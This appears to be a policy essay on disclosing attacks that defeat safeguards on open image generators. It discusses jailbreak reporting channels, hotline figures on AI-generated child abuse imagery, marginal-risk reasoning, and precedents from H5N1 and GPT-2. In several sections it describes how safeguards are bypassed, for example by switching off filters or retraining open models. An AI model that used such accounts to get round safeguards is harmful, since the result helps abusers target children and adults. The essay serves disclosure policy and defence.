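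This part of the plan suits open weights well because it doesn't require a single operator. A model host, or a business running its own copy, could subscribe to the same tag as the developer, which would make them much easier to find. But somebody would have to check who the subscribers were, because offenders run copies too and could exploit an early report of a working attack.

FLARE-AI, the tool that Longpre and colleagues released in 2026, puts some of this into practice. A researcher can fill in one form and send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. The team first surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. The tool's definition of a flaw covers any conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a safety or security policy, which includes a broken safeguard on a model that nobody operates.

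The survey found few places to send such a report. None of the 12 reporting systems belongs to a developer of open image models or to a model host. Four are run by AI companies and accept reports only about those companies' own AI systems. The other eight accept reports about any AI system, and include the CERT Coordination Center's form and the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm done by AI. Only three of the 12 allow anonymous reports, which may deter researchers who are unsure whether their tests were legal. Hugging Face, a large model host, helped develop FLARE-AI, so researchers may soon have a way to report to at least one host.

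FLARE-AI does not accept reports about child abuse imagery, however. If a researcher indicates at the start that the report involves CSAM, real or synthetic, the tool blocks the submission and directs them to the authorities. This is a sensible precaution, as possessing or sending the evidence can be illegal and only one of the 12 forms gave any guidance on the matter. (Google's programme did send people to a separate page for illegal content.) But it means the tool does not inform the developer and the hosts, who might do something about the model.

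To get around this, the child-safety organisations suggested sending the evidence to a hotline and a second report, without any sensitive material, to everyone else. Some experts also wanted to drop the free-text boxes, so that the second report would contain little more than the model's name and a statement that someone had flagged a CSAM risk. That is close to the bare finding, the artefact least useful to an offender. A developer would learn that something was wrong but not how to reproduce it, and would need a trusted contact for the rest. A report about sexual images of adults would not trigger the block, although it could contain pictures that humiliate a real person.

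The fullest recent proposal, in Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), is for an independent clearinghouse that would vet the people who submit jailbreaks, grade severity by a public standard, tell all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once, and let the finder publish after a limited embargo. They report that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with definite routes for reporting jailbreaks, mostly under agreements that can silence the finder indefinitely. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. When Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a serious jailbreak in October 2025, the only reply was automated.

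Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal assumes that a company told of a jailbreak "can usually implement a fix". Google disputes this even for models on its own servers, saying that such problems need long-term work across disciplines and that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that, given a few examples, some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks. That is a good answer for a hosted model, where the developer can add the defence for every user, and for a business that runs an open model behind its own filters. It does not work for private copies of an open model.

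For open image generators, the clearinghouse could still vet researchers, warn several developers whose models share a weakness, and keep prompts and outputs confidential while allowing a general account to be published. The proposal currently lists AI developers and governments as recipients, and would need to add model hosts and services.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to publish each model's time-to-fix, but weights that have already been downloaded would never have one, so an embargo that waited for it would never end. The embargo could instead end once the developer has checked the next model, the hosts have decided which files to remove, and the known services have had time to adjust their filters. All of them can work to a deadline without waiting for the old copies to disappear.

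## What does documented misuse show about the harm a publication could add?

The delay calculations used an invented value for $k$, the harm that publishing an attack would add each month. Nobody can observe that harm directly, because it is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the paper. But hotlines count abusive images, academics count the models people use to make them, and victims have begun to sue. These records give a rough idea of how easy abuse already is, and therefore how much easier a published attack could make it.

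### What the hotline figures count

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British hotline and one of the few in the world allowed to search for child abuse imagery as well as act on public reports. In 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 in 2024. The analysts put 65% of the AI videos in the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

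In October 2026 the IWF announced that it had found more AI images of child sexual abuse in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the figures as 6,310 and 4,512.

The total for 2025 appears as both 8,029 and 4,512. Most of the difference is video, because the new figures, including the 4,512, cover only still images, as InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026) explains. Adding the 3,443 videos gives 7,955, which is still 74 short of 8,029. IWF does not appear to have explained this gap. Drawings and other non-photographic images can't account for it, because IWF counts them separately and there were 82 of them.

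IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a combined total of 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025. Subtracting the 2025 total leaves about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all of them still images.

| AI-generated material assessed by IWF | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing it | 193 | 491 | no figure |
| Still images | about 7,000 | 4,512 (4,586 if worked out from the total) | 6,310 |
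| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | no figure |
| Images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 | no figure |

The number of stills fell by about a third in 2025, so the 40% rise in 2026 is from a low base. There were slightly fewer stills in six months of 2026 than in all of 2024, but at that pace the full-year total will be well above 2024's.

IWF's analysts think some offenders switched from stills to video when several open video models came out in 2025, though they do not record this systematically. The counts also depend on where the analysts look and what the public reports. The 8,029 items in 2025 came from 491 reports, an average of about 16 items per report, compared with about 36 in 2024. A single large collection could therefore noticeably change a year's total.

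The counts also miss a growing number of AI-generated images. Analysts label an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata indicates this, so as the images become more realistic, more of them are probably recorded as photographs. Other images never leave private computers or encrypted networks, where IWF cannot see them.

These figures are good evidence that the abuse is real and that video now makes up a large part of it. They are much weaker evidence of how fast it is growing, and they are far too noisy to show the effect of one research paper.

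Hotline counts are also a poor measure of how common the abuse is. IWF confirmed 311,610 reports of all kinds in 2025, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), so only about one in 635 contained realistic AI imagery. Yet at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said that someone had turned pictures of them into sexual deepfakes in the past year, according to a survey by UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and Interpol that IWF cites. Most of those pictures presumably never reached a hotline.

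### Offline models and hosted services

IWF reports that offenders who make these images still prefer open models because no company monitors or blocks their requests. Its analysts have seen offenders on dark web forums advise one another against cloud services, for fear that a company's records could identify them. Some forums ban members who try to use such services.

On one forum in December 2025, the analysts found 202 models for making abusive images. Some depicted identified victims of past abuse, and others depicted child actors and other children in the public eye. IWF believes many more are in circulation. It has no count of their users, but the busiest threads for sharing models have had tens of thousands of views.

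The members of these forums care a great deal about anonymity, so they may not be typical. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) describes a California case that alleges much less careful behaviour. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI earlier in 2026. In July, two more plaintiffs joined, and the plaintiffs added Stability AI, which develops open image models, as a defendant.

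One plaintiff alleges that her stepfather used Grok, SpaceXAI's hosted chatbot, to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from a single photograph of her as a child. The plaintiffs say that the company sent one tip about this to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, without the abusive images, and did not give investigators the stepfather's internet address when they asked. SpaceXAI did not respond to a request for comment.

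The claim against Stability AI is about open weights. The Tennessee plaintiffs allege that the perpetrator in their case used a phone app that relied on Stability AI's image tools. Their law firm, Lieff Cabraser, also alleges that the company trained early models on a dataset known to contain CSAM, and later dropped stronger restrictions because they had made a model less popular. Stability AI calls any suggestion that safety is not a top priority "categorically wrong" and says it has robust safeguards.

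These are all allegations, but if they are true, neither perpetrator needed a research paper. One used a hosted service that accepted his requests, and the other used an app somebody else had built.

The app makes this less reassuring. Most people could not turn a technical description into a working attack, but one skilled person could do it and sell them the result. Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a few developers and model hosts supply a larger group of people who alter models, and who in turn supply apps that anyone can use. They cite figures from the research company Graphika showing that 34 providers of synthetic intimate imagery drew more than 24 million visitors in September 2023. A published attack might therefore reach many people through apps even if very few offenders read it.

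### Models of adults

Much of the production of sexual deepfakes of adults has happened in the open, which makes it easier to study. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models intended to depict identifiable people on two large model hosts. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to people with fewer than 10,000 followers on social media.

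The Oxford Internet Institute team studied the models' names, tags, descriptions and download counts without generating any images. In a closer analysis of 2,000 of the models, the team found that 96% depicted women, and found no sign that any of the women had consented.

The number of cases of abuse may be lower or higher than the 15 million downloads. Not every model of a real person is for sexual images, and one user may download dozens. But one download can produce any number of pictures, and the team could not see models that people share privately. Uploaders also have a reason to hide what a model is for, because the hosts' rules forbid sexual models of real people.

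Kamachee and colleagues compared ten popular families of open video models. They could not measure non-consensual videos directly, so they used sexual content in general as a proxy. On a large model host and an archive of it, one family accounted for about 62% of the search results for sexual models and 41% of those for other models. The same family accounted for 94% of the sexual videos on the host and 91% of the other videos. By that last measure, its large share of sexual videos mainly reflects its large share of all open-model videos.

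*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of sexual deepfakes on an anonymous forum, also found heavy concentration, attributing 42.4% of the images to one family of open models and 66.5% of the videos to another. The developers of the video models say they filtered inappropriate content out of the training data, but users can still retrain the models to produce it. We don't know how good the filtering was, so this is not a clean test of filtering as a safeguard. Still, a developer's statement that it filtered its data doesn't guarantee much protection.

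### Marginal risk

The figures so far measure how much abuse there is, but a researcher deciding whether to publish needs to know how much a paper would add. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out this idea for model releases in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Marginal risk is the harm a release adds to what was already possible. They objected that many warnings about open models did not compare them with closed models or with older technology such as web search.

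In their framework, an analyst first identifies a threat, then assesses how much of the harm already exists and what defences there are against it. After that, the analyst looks for evidence that the release adds to that harm, and considers how easily people could defend against the addition and what assumptions the answer depends on. The same steps work for a paper that describes an attack.

Publishing an attack can add almost no harm when offenders can already get around the safeguard. The first widely used open image model came with a filter that checked finished pictures, and in 2022 Javier Rando and colleagues showed that the filter was vulnerable to attack. But as Kamachee and colleagues point out, anyone who had downloaded the model could already switch the filter off. Developers learned something about filters from the paper, but offenders didn't need it. On a hosted service, where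 users can't switch the filter off, the same attack would have helped offenders until the company fixed the vulnerability.

The general point is easier to see with a formula. Let $c_0$ be the effort required by the easiest existing way to make a certain kind of image, and $c_1$ the effort required by the published attack. Let $N(c)$ be the number of people who want such images enough to make an effort of $c$ or more. The number of people the attack adds is then

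$$\Delta N = N(\min(c_0,c_1)) - N(c_0).$$

If the attack is no easier than what people can already do, $\Delta N$ is zero, however technically impressive it is. Suppose the easiest existing route takes 20 hours. An attack that takes a specialist 100 hours adds nobody. If somebody packages that attack so that it takes one hour, it adds everyone willing to spend more than one hour but less than 20.

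Effort here has to include the risk of arrest, which is why a cautious offender may choose a hard-to-install open model over a hosted service that is ready in minutes. The formula also leaves out people who already make abusive images. They may use a better attack to make more images or more realistic ones, so publication could still do harm even if $\Delta N = 0$.

### Where offenders get their methods

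Most of the direct evidence is about methods that offenders pass on to one another. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet says that in March 2023 IWF found a guide to making abusive images with a mainstream model. Offenders had shared the guide widely on dark web forums. In May 2023 IWF found another guide, to making abusive models, and it has since found shorter ones. The factsheet also says that offenders adapt off-the-shelf models and sell them at a significant profit.

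The first of these guides appeared about seven months after the first widely used open image model came out in August 2022, and more than a year before NYU Tandon reported that researchers had broken seven concept-removal methods. The models offenders were using didn't have that kind of safeguard, so they didn't have to wait for academics to defeat it.

The IWF describes forums where members exchange models, instructions and advice, and where a few skilled people gain a large following. One offender shared links to models of 128 victims. Knowledge spreads in these forums as it does in an ordinary hobbyist community, and a newcomer would find a guide written for the purpose much more useful than an academic paper.

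Some evidence points the other way, since the basic tools came from research. The LoRA, the common kind of adapter, began as a method Microsoft researchers published in 2021 for customising language models cheaply. The IWF now says it is driving the rapid spread of AI-generated CSAM. Kamachee and colleagues report that early sexual misuse of open image models mostly targeted celebrities, and that a personalisation technique released in September 2022, followed by easier software from enthusiasts, extended it to private individuals.

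Both were general methods with many lawful uses, not attacks on safeguards, and suppressing them would have been hard to justify. But they show that offenders can benefit from published research within months, once other people have turned it into convenient software. They also suggest that a paper's effect depends on how useful its method is to everyone, because lawful users do most of the development that makes the method easy to use.

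None of the studies described here measured how many offenders read or use published attacks on safeguards. The IWF doesn't mention offenders doing so, but that is only weak evidence that they don't, because its analysts mainly see finished images, shared models and forum discussions. Metadata may show which model and adapters someone used, but it is easy to remove, and someone who applied an academic attack on a private computer might leave no visible sign of it.

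### Why most attacks may add little

Many researchers will conclude that publishing an attack does little harm, because abuse is already easy. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, note that many older models trained on unfiltered data are still available, as are models already stripped of their safeguards. A person who can download one of those does not need to break a safeguard. The IWF adds that single applications now produce abusive images with minimal effort, and that some newer models no longer need an adapter for what used to require one.

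OpenAI's DALL-E 2 also supports the view that published attacks matter less than access to the weights. OpenAI released the model in April 2022, kept it on its own servers, used several safeguards, and could suspend users. Researchers later found ways to get some sexual images out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it successfully, at scale, to make intimate images of particular people. An open model released four months later had weaker safeguards and soon became a common tool for making such images.

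This comparison is suggestive, but the two models differed in their training data as well as in who controlled them, and OpenAI could respond to an attack after it was published. The allegations about Grok are a warning that keeping a model on a company's servers does little good if the safeguards are weak.

The argument seems right for an attack on an old open model. If a version without the safeguard is already available and produces pictures of the same quality, then $c_0$ is the effort of downloading it. An academic attack is very unlikely to be easier. Even releasing altered weights would add little in this narrow sense, although it could create another copy that hosts and police have to deal with.

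### When an attack could still widen the pool

The claim that abuse is already easy is less true of some images than of others. IWF says that many of the images its analysts see come from powerful hardware and complex methods that can take months to master. It also says that single applications require minimal effort. Both can be true, because almost anyone can make some kind of abusive image but far fewer people can make the most realistic ones. *Harm without limits* also reports that skilled producers still have a market, which they would not have if everyone could do the same work at home.

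An easier method could therefore bring in people who have so far lacked the skill or patience, possibly in large numbers. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet cites an estimate that up to 840,000 people in the UK have a sexual interest in children. That figure is an upper limit on how many people have the interest, and it does not show how many would make AI images at any given level of effort. But even 1% of it would be 8,400 people, so a small change in the effort required could matter.

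Kamachee and colleagues argue that friction, meaning anything that makes misuse slower or more troublesome, reduces harm even if it can't prevent all of it. If that is right, a publication that removes friction must increase harm. A researcher who argues that safeguards are worth building because they deter casual offenders can't consistently claim that publishing a simple way around them makes no difference.

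The rise in video is the best evidence that better protection for new models would matter too. Older image models, with or without safeguards, were available throughout 2025. Offenders still took up new open video models as soon as these appeared, and IWF's count of videos rose from 13 to 3,443 in one year. Some of that increase may come from where analysts looked, but it is unlikely that all of it does. Offenders evidently want the newest capabilities, so an old model without safeguards is a poor substitute for a new one.

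Suppose a developer releases a much better video model with filtered training data and safeguards that resist retraining. For images of that quality, $c_0$ would be high, at least for a while. Publishing a general attack that removed the safeguards with little effort could then add a great deal of harm, even though an equally clever attack on a 2022 image model would have added almost none. The evidence on filtered training data suggests this scenario is realistic. The marginal risk of publishing ways around safeguards therefore rises as the safeguards improve.

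How much harm a publication adds depends on what offenders and hobbyists would have discovered anyway. If they would have found the same method three months later, publication adds only the harm of those three months. The video models in *From Celebrities to Anyone* suggest that ordinary retraining by users may sometimes be enough for misuse, in which case an academic attack adds little, even for a new model. But an attack that works on many models may be harder to find by trial and error, and it would save users from starting again with each release.

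Measuring each new method's risk only against what people can already do can also understate the combined harm. Each method may add only a little and then become part of the baseline for judging the next, so many small additions can make a large difference without any single paper looking dangerous. Adapters, personalisation methods and convenient software each lowered the effort somewhat, and together they turned a specialist activity into one that needs hardly any skill.

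For a particular attack, it is probably most useful to establish whether a comparable model without the safeguard is already in circulation. If one is, publishing the attack is unlikely to add many offenders. If not, the ease of making abusive images with older models is a weak reason to publish, and the researcher has to consider how general the attack is, how easy skilled people could make it, and how soon somebody else would find it.

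## How have other fields handled publications that could be misused?

Biologists have argued about whether to publish research that could be misused since at least 2011, when two teams wrote papers about a more dangerous form of H5N1 bird flu. AI developers had a similar argument in 2019 about GPT-2, a model that wrote convincing text. In both cases, some people tried to withhold part of the work, but all of it was public within a year.

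### The bird flu papers

In 2011 the H5N1 flu virus was devastating bird populations. It had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between humans. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin-Madison each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers usually use to model human infection. The US government funded both studies. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta that September and sent the paper to *Science*, while Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

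The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government on research that could be misused, reviewed both papers. It had no legal power over either journal. There was also no precedent for withholding the results of a publicly funded project after submission, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*.

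In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the papers only after removing the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the board thought the risk of deliberate misuse outweighed the likely benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of wild birds. The board still wanted some people to have the details, and *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes a plan to share them with authorised researchers, which would now be called gated access.

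The plan lasted about three months. Twenty-two scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization in Geneva in February 2012 and called for full publication. A few days later the US government asked the board to review revised manuscripts, which included more information about how easily the altered viruses spread. In March the board reversed itself. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to recommend the same for Fouchier's, according to Gerald Epstein of the research organisation RAND (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

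The official reason was that the work now looked less dangerous than it had at first. Ken Berns, a board member, gave another reason in *One Study, Two Paths*. The board had found no good international way to get the missing details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to do it. Both reasons probably mattered. The lack of an agency affected both papers equally, so it can't explain why six members still objected to one and none to the other.

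*Nature* put Kawaoka's revised paper online in full on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's revised paper in full later that year. The board had recommended restricting the details to approved researchers, but nobody had yet agreed to run such a system. Without someone to vet applicants in many countries and take the blame for mistakes, the only choices left were to publish everything or to keep the details from legitimate researchers too. A team that wants to share attack code for an image generator only with vetted colleagues has the same problem on a smaller scale.

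### From the paper to the grant

The influenza researchers voluntarily paused this kind of work in January 2012. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Meanwhile, the US government started writing rules, nearly all of which apply before an experiment begins.

Under a March 2012 policy, funding agencies had to look closely at proposals that combined any of 15 dangerous pathogens or toxins with any of seven kinds of result. In 2013 the health department added seven conditions for funding experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. One was that the virus could also arise through natural evolution. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important of the seven, because research on a virus that would never otherwise exist creates a danger and protects hardly anyone. Another condition was that researchers expected to share the results broadly.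 In 2017 the White House changed this to communicating them "responsibly", which allows researchers to withhold some information.

The government also paused funding for some of this research in October 2014, after accidents at its own laboratories. The health department lifted its pause in 2017 and began reviewing proposals itself, above the level of the funding agency. It reviewed four in the next seven years. Yet in one survey, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Epstein concludes that either they misunderstood the definition or most of the research was escaping review, and finds neither explanation reassuring. Any disclosure rule that relies on researchers to recognise their own work as risky could fail in the same way.

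A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House issued an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). The order called for a revised or new policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. An independent body is to review proposals that might come close to that definition.

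The policy has only one paragraph on publication, and it is mostly advice. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures, and editors "could consider" stricter review than usual. If a journal asks, authors must describe the precautions they took. The safeguards for a funded project may include telling the publisher before submitting a manuscript. So 15 years after the dispute began, the government has much stronger control over which experiments it pays for, but journals still decide what to print.

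The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad definitions would hamper the response to future outbreaks, as the infectious disease centre CIDRAP reported in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the vague wording will confuse researchers, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, says in its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* that research flagged under the 2025 order remains paused until the agency sets its own requirements.

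### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It called its plan "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing the approach from software security.

OpenAI planned to release the model in stages, smallest version first. It published a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes this as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

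Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that much of the criticism of OpenAI for withholding GPT-2 also used arguments from software security. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he accepted that there were dangers but argued that they made openness more important, because defenders needed the tools. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, reasoning that defenders should study what an attacker would do. The team published the code and gave out the larger weights by email for some months before making them public. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, contrasted OpenAI's delay of several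 months with the month or so that is common for software flaws.

OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), reported "minimal evidence of misuse" and gave this as one reason for releasing the larger models. It also cited beneficial uses and what OpenAI had learned from outside partners. The lack of evidence doesn't show whether the delay was worthwhile. Little misuse may have been found because the model was never very dangerous, because the delay worked, or because fake text, such as a product review, looks much like the real thing and went unnoticed. We can't tell which explanation is right, because no comparable model was released all at once under the same conditions.

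*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that some experts still recommend staged release while others dispute it, and gives an example of how it can fail. Stability AI planned to offer its image model Stable Diffusion on its own servers before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened. Staged release provides extra time only while the developer controls the model and nobody else can copy or rebuild it.

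### True information that does harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of problem in his 2011 paper *Information Hazards*, which defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The 2026 US policy on pathogens uses the term in its definition of serious consequences for society.

Bostrom distinguishes hazards by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something already public, which helps an attacker narrow countless possibilities to the ones that worry experts.

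For an attack on an image generator, altered weights, prompts and code are data hazards, and a description of the method is an idea hazard. The finding alone that a safeguard failed is mostly an attention hazard. This hazard is fairly small when everyone in the field already considers that kind of safeguard weak, but if a report showed that one new model is much easier to break than its rivals, offenders would learn which model to download.

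Secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom notes that *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. The attempt to remove a few technical details from the H5N1 research also became news around the world, though Fouchier had contributed to the publicity by telling the press that the virus was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

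Bostrom's paper catalogues ways that knowledge can cause harm, but it doesn't estimate how common these harms are or compare them with the benefits of knowledge. Calling a paper an information hazard therefore doesn't settle whether to publish it.

### When one team can decide for everyone

The two Brown students could undo OpenAI's decision because it takes only one publisher to make something public. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this leads to too many releases even when everyone means well. If several people can each take an action that affects all of them, and each relies on personal judgement, the person most likely to act is the one who most underestimates the harm. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this with the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder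 is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

Suppose ten teams independently discover the same attack, and publishing it would in fact do more harm than good. Each team judges the matter carefully and has only a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all ten hold back is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is

$$1-(1-0.1)^{10}\approx 0.65.$$

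If ten teams decide independently and each is right 90% of the time, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will publish when it shouldn't. To reduce that risk to 10%, each team would have to cut its error rate to about 1%. If the teams instead published only when at least six of the ten were in favour, the chance of a wrong release would be about 0.015%.

The result depends heavily on how independent the teams are. If they all read the same evidence and make the same mistake, the risk is 10% however many teams there are, and a vote doesn't reduce it. Real research groups are partly independent, since they go to the same conferences but have different funders and temperaments.

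Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should give some weight to what the others would do. There are two good objections. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede history doesn't clearly support the principle. Many valuable things happened because one person ignored everyone else, and full disclosure in software security arguably began that way. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people who know they are fallible, and know that others face the same choice, will already be more cautious. In the example, a team that knew about the other nine would demand much stronger evidence before publishing.

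That reply depends on knowing that the other teams exist. A group that has broken a safeguard usually doesn't know how many others have done the same and kept quiet, because a team that decides against publishing leaves no paper to find. The group can still ask a few outsiders for their judgement before releasing anything it can't take back.

### Does publishing help attackers or defenders more?

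In a 2020 paper, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, both then at the University of Oxford, argued that AI researchers should work out for their own field whether publishing research increases or reduces misuse, instead of adopting the answer from software security. The paper lists the factors that the answer depends on. It considers only misuse, so the other benefits of open science have to be weighed separately.

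On the attackers' side, Shevlane and Dafoe first consider what they call counterfactual possession, which is whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication. Attackers might discover it themselves or learn it from one another. They might also get it from another research team that publishes soon afterwards, but Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this possibility and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If every team assumes that another will publish anyway, one of them will publish. This is good advice for writing a rule, but following it can lead researchers to overstate the harm a particular paper would add.

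The next factor is attackers' ability to absorb and apply the research. They have to come across it, understand it, and be able to use it without much more money, equipment or skill. Knowledge developed for defence can also help attackers. For example, the design of a system that detects fakes can help someone make fakes that escape it.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. A new insight mainly helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves, code helps people with less skill, and trained weights help those who couldn't afford to train the model themselves.

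Defenders also gain only if the knowledge is new to them and they can use it. A warning is valuable when there are many hidden weaknesses and nobody knew of this one, and redundant when the danger is obvious. The benefit also depends on how many more people will work on a fix once they hear of the problem, whether an effective fix exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it. There may be no fix if the weakness is part of the system's basic design. A company can fix its own website at once, but other fixes may require millions of people to adopt them.

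Software does well on nearly all of these points, and other fields do worse. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was for buildings all over the world to give up master keys, which people find useful. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Designs for enriching uranium are worse still, because knowing how to build a centrifuge doesn't help anyone protect themselves from a nuclear weapon.

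Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI to be closer to these cases than to software, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social life. Criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited the way people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Detecting the fakes may help, but attackers can train their systems against a detector, and checking every phone call would be expensive and intrusive. They tentatively conclude that publication will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software.

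### The factors applied to open image models

An attack on a safeguard looks more like a software flaw than GPT-2 did. Somebody has found a weakness in a protective mechanism, so the norms of software security seem to fit. The table compares the two cases on each factor.

| Factor | Flaw in ordinary software | Attack on an open image model's safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it themselves? | Often | Probably, for old or weak safeguards; less likely for a general attack on a strong one |
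| Do attackers share what they know? | Yes | Yes, through forums and written guides |
| Can they use a paper? | Some can | Few can, until someone turns it into an app |
| Did defenders already know? | Usually not | Often, since concept removal has failed many times |
| Will more people work on a solution? | The maker, and often outside firms | A few developers and academic groups |
| Does an effective solution exist? | Nearly always | Only for the next model, and perhaps not a complete one |
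| Can the solution reach everyone? | Yes, though slowly | Not private copies |

The comparison fails in the last two rows, which matter most for defence. No choice about what to publish can change those rows for models already released. The attackers' rows depend on what a researcher releases, so restraint can make a difference there.

When a paper only describes an attack, few people are in the Goldilocks zone, meaning that they can rebuild the attack from the paper but could not have devised it. They include some of those who alter models and supply them to apps. Publishing code widens the zone to hobbyists, and publishing altered weights widens it to almost anyone with a suitable computer. Defenders have less need of the code and weights. A developer mainly has to know that the safeguard failed and roughly why, and usually employs people who can rebuild the attack. Academics testing a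 new safeguard do benefit from code, because otherwise they may test it against a poor imitation of the attack. But they are a small group, and Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers can share such tools among scientists only.

The value of a warning also changes over time. Developers learn little from another paper showing that a familiar type of concept removal fails. When a developer claims that a new safeguard resists retraining, and businesses and lawmakers believe the claim, a paper disproving it is very valuable. Unfortunately, that is also when releasing the full attack adds the most risk.

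Shevlane and Dafoe add that researchers should judge a whole line of work, not only a single paper. GPT-2's text was hard to steer, so some people dismissed its danger, but later models had begun to solve that problem within the year. Likewise, an attack that is slow or spoils the picture may look harmless by itself but give the next team most of what it needs.

### Where the comparison with biology fails

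Biology has the most experience of holding research back, but its rules are designed for rare catastrophes. A biologist deciding whether to publish H5N1 research has to consider a pandemic that could kill millions of people but has a tiny, unknown probability, and may never learn whether the decision was right. Sexual images made with AI already harm individual children and adults every day. With image generators, the harm is common enough that researchers could eventually use better records to learn which kinds of release make it worse.

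The need for skill protects the public much more in biology than in image generation. Even with a complete paper, everyone who tries to recreate an altered virus needs a laboratory, materials and years of training. An attack on an image model needs a skilled person only once, because others can copy the finished file. Removing some details from a paper may therefore give less lasting protection than it would in biology, and keeping finished code and weights private is more important.

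More people also want to make abusive images than to start a pandemic. A pandemic would threaten whoever started it, which should discourage nearly everyone. Someone who makes abusive images at home gets what they wanted and runs some risk of arrest, but is in no danger from the images.

The American shift from controlling papers to controlling grants is hard to copy for a related reason. The H5N1 experiments were dangerous in themselves, since an altered virus could escape from a laboratory even if nobody published the work. Testing an attack on an image model may produce illegal images, which is a reason to control how researchers run the tests, but most of the danger to the public comes from what researchers release.

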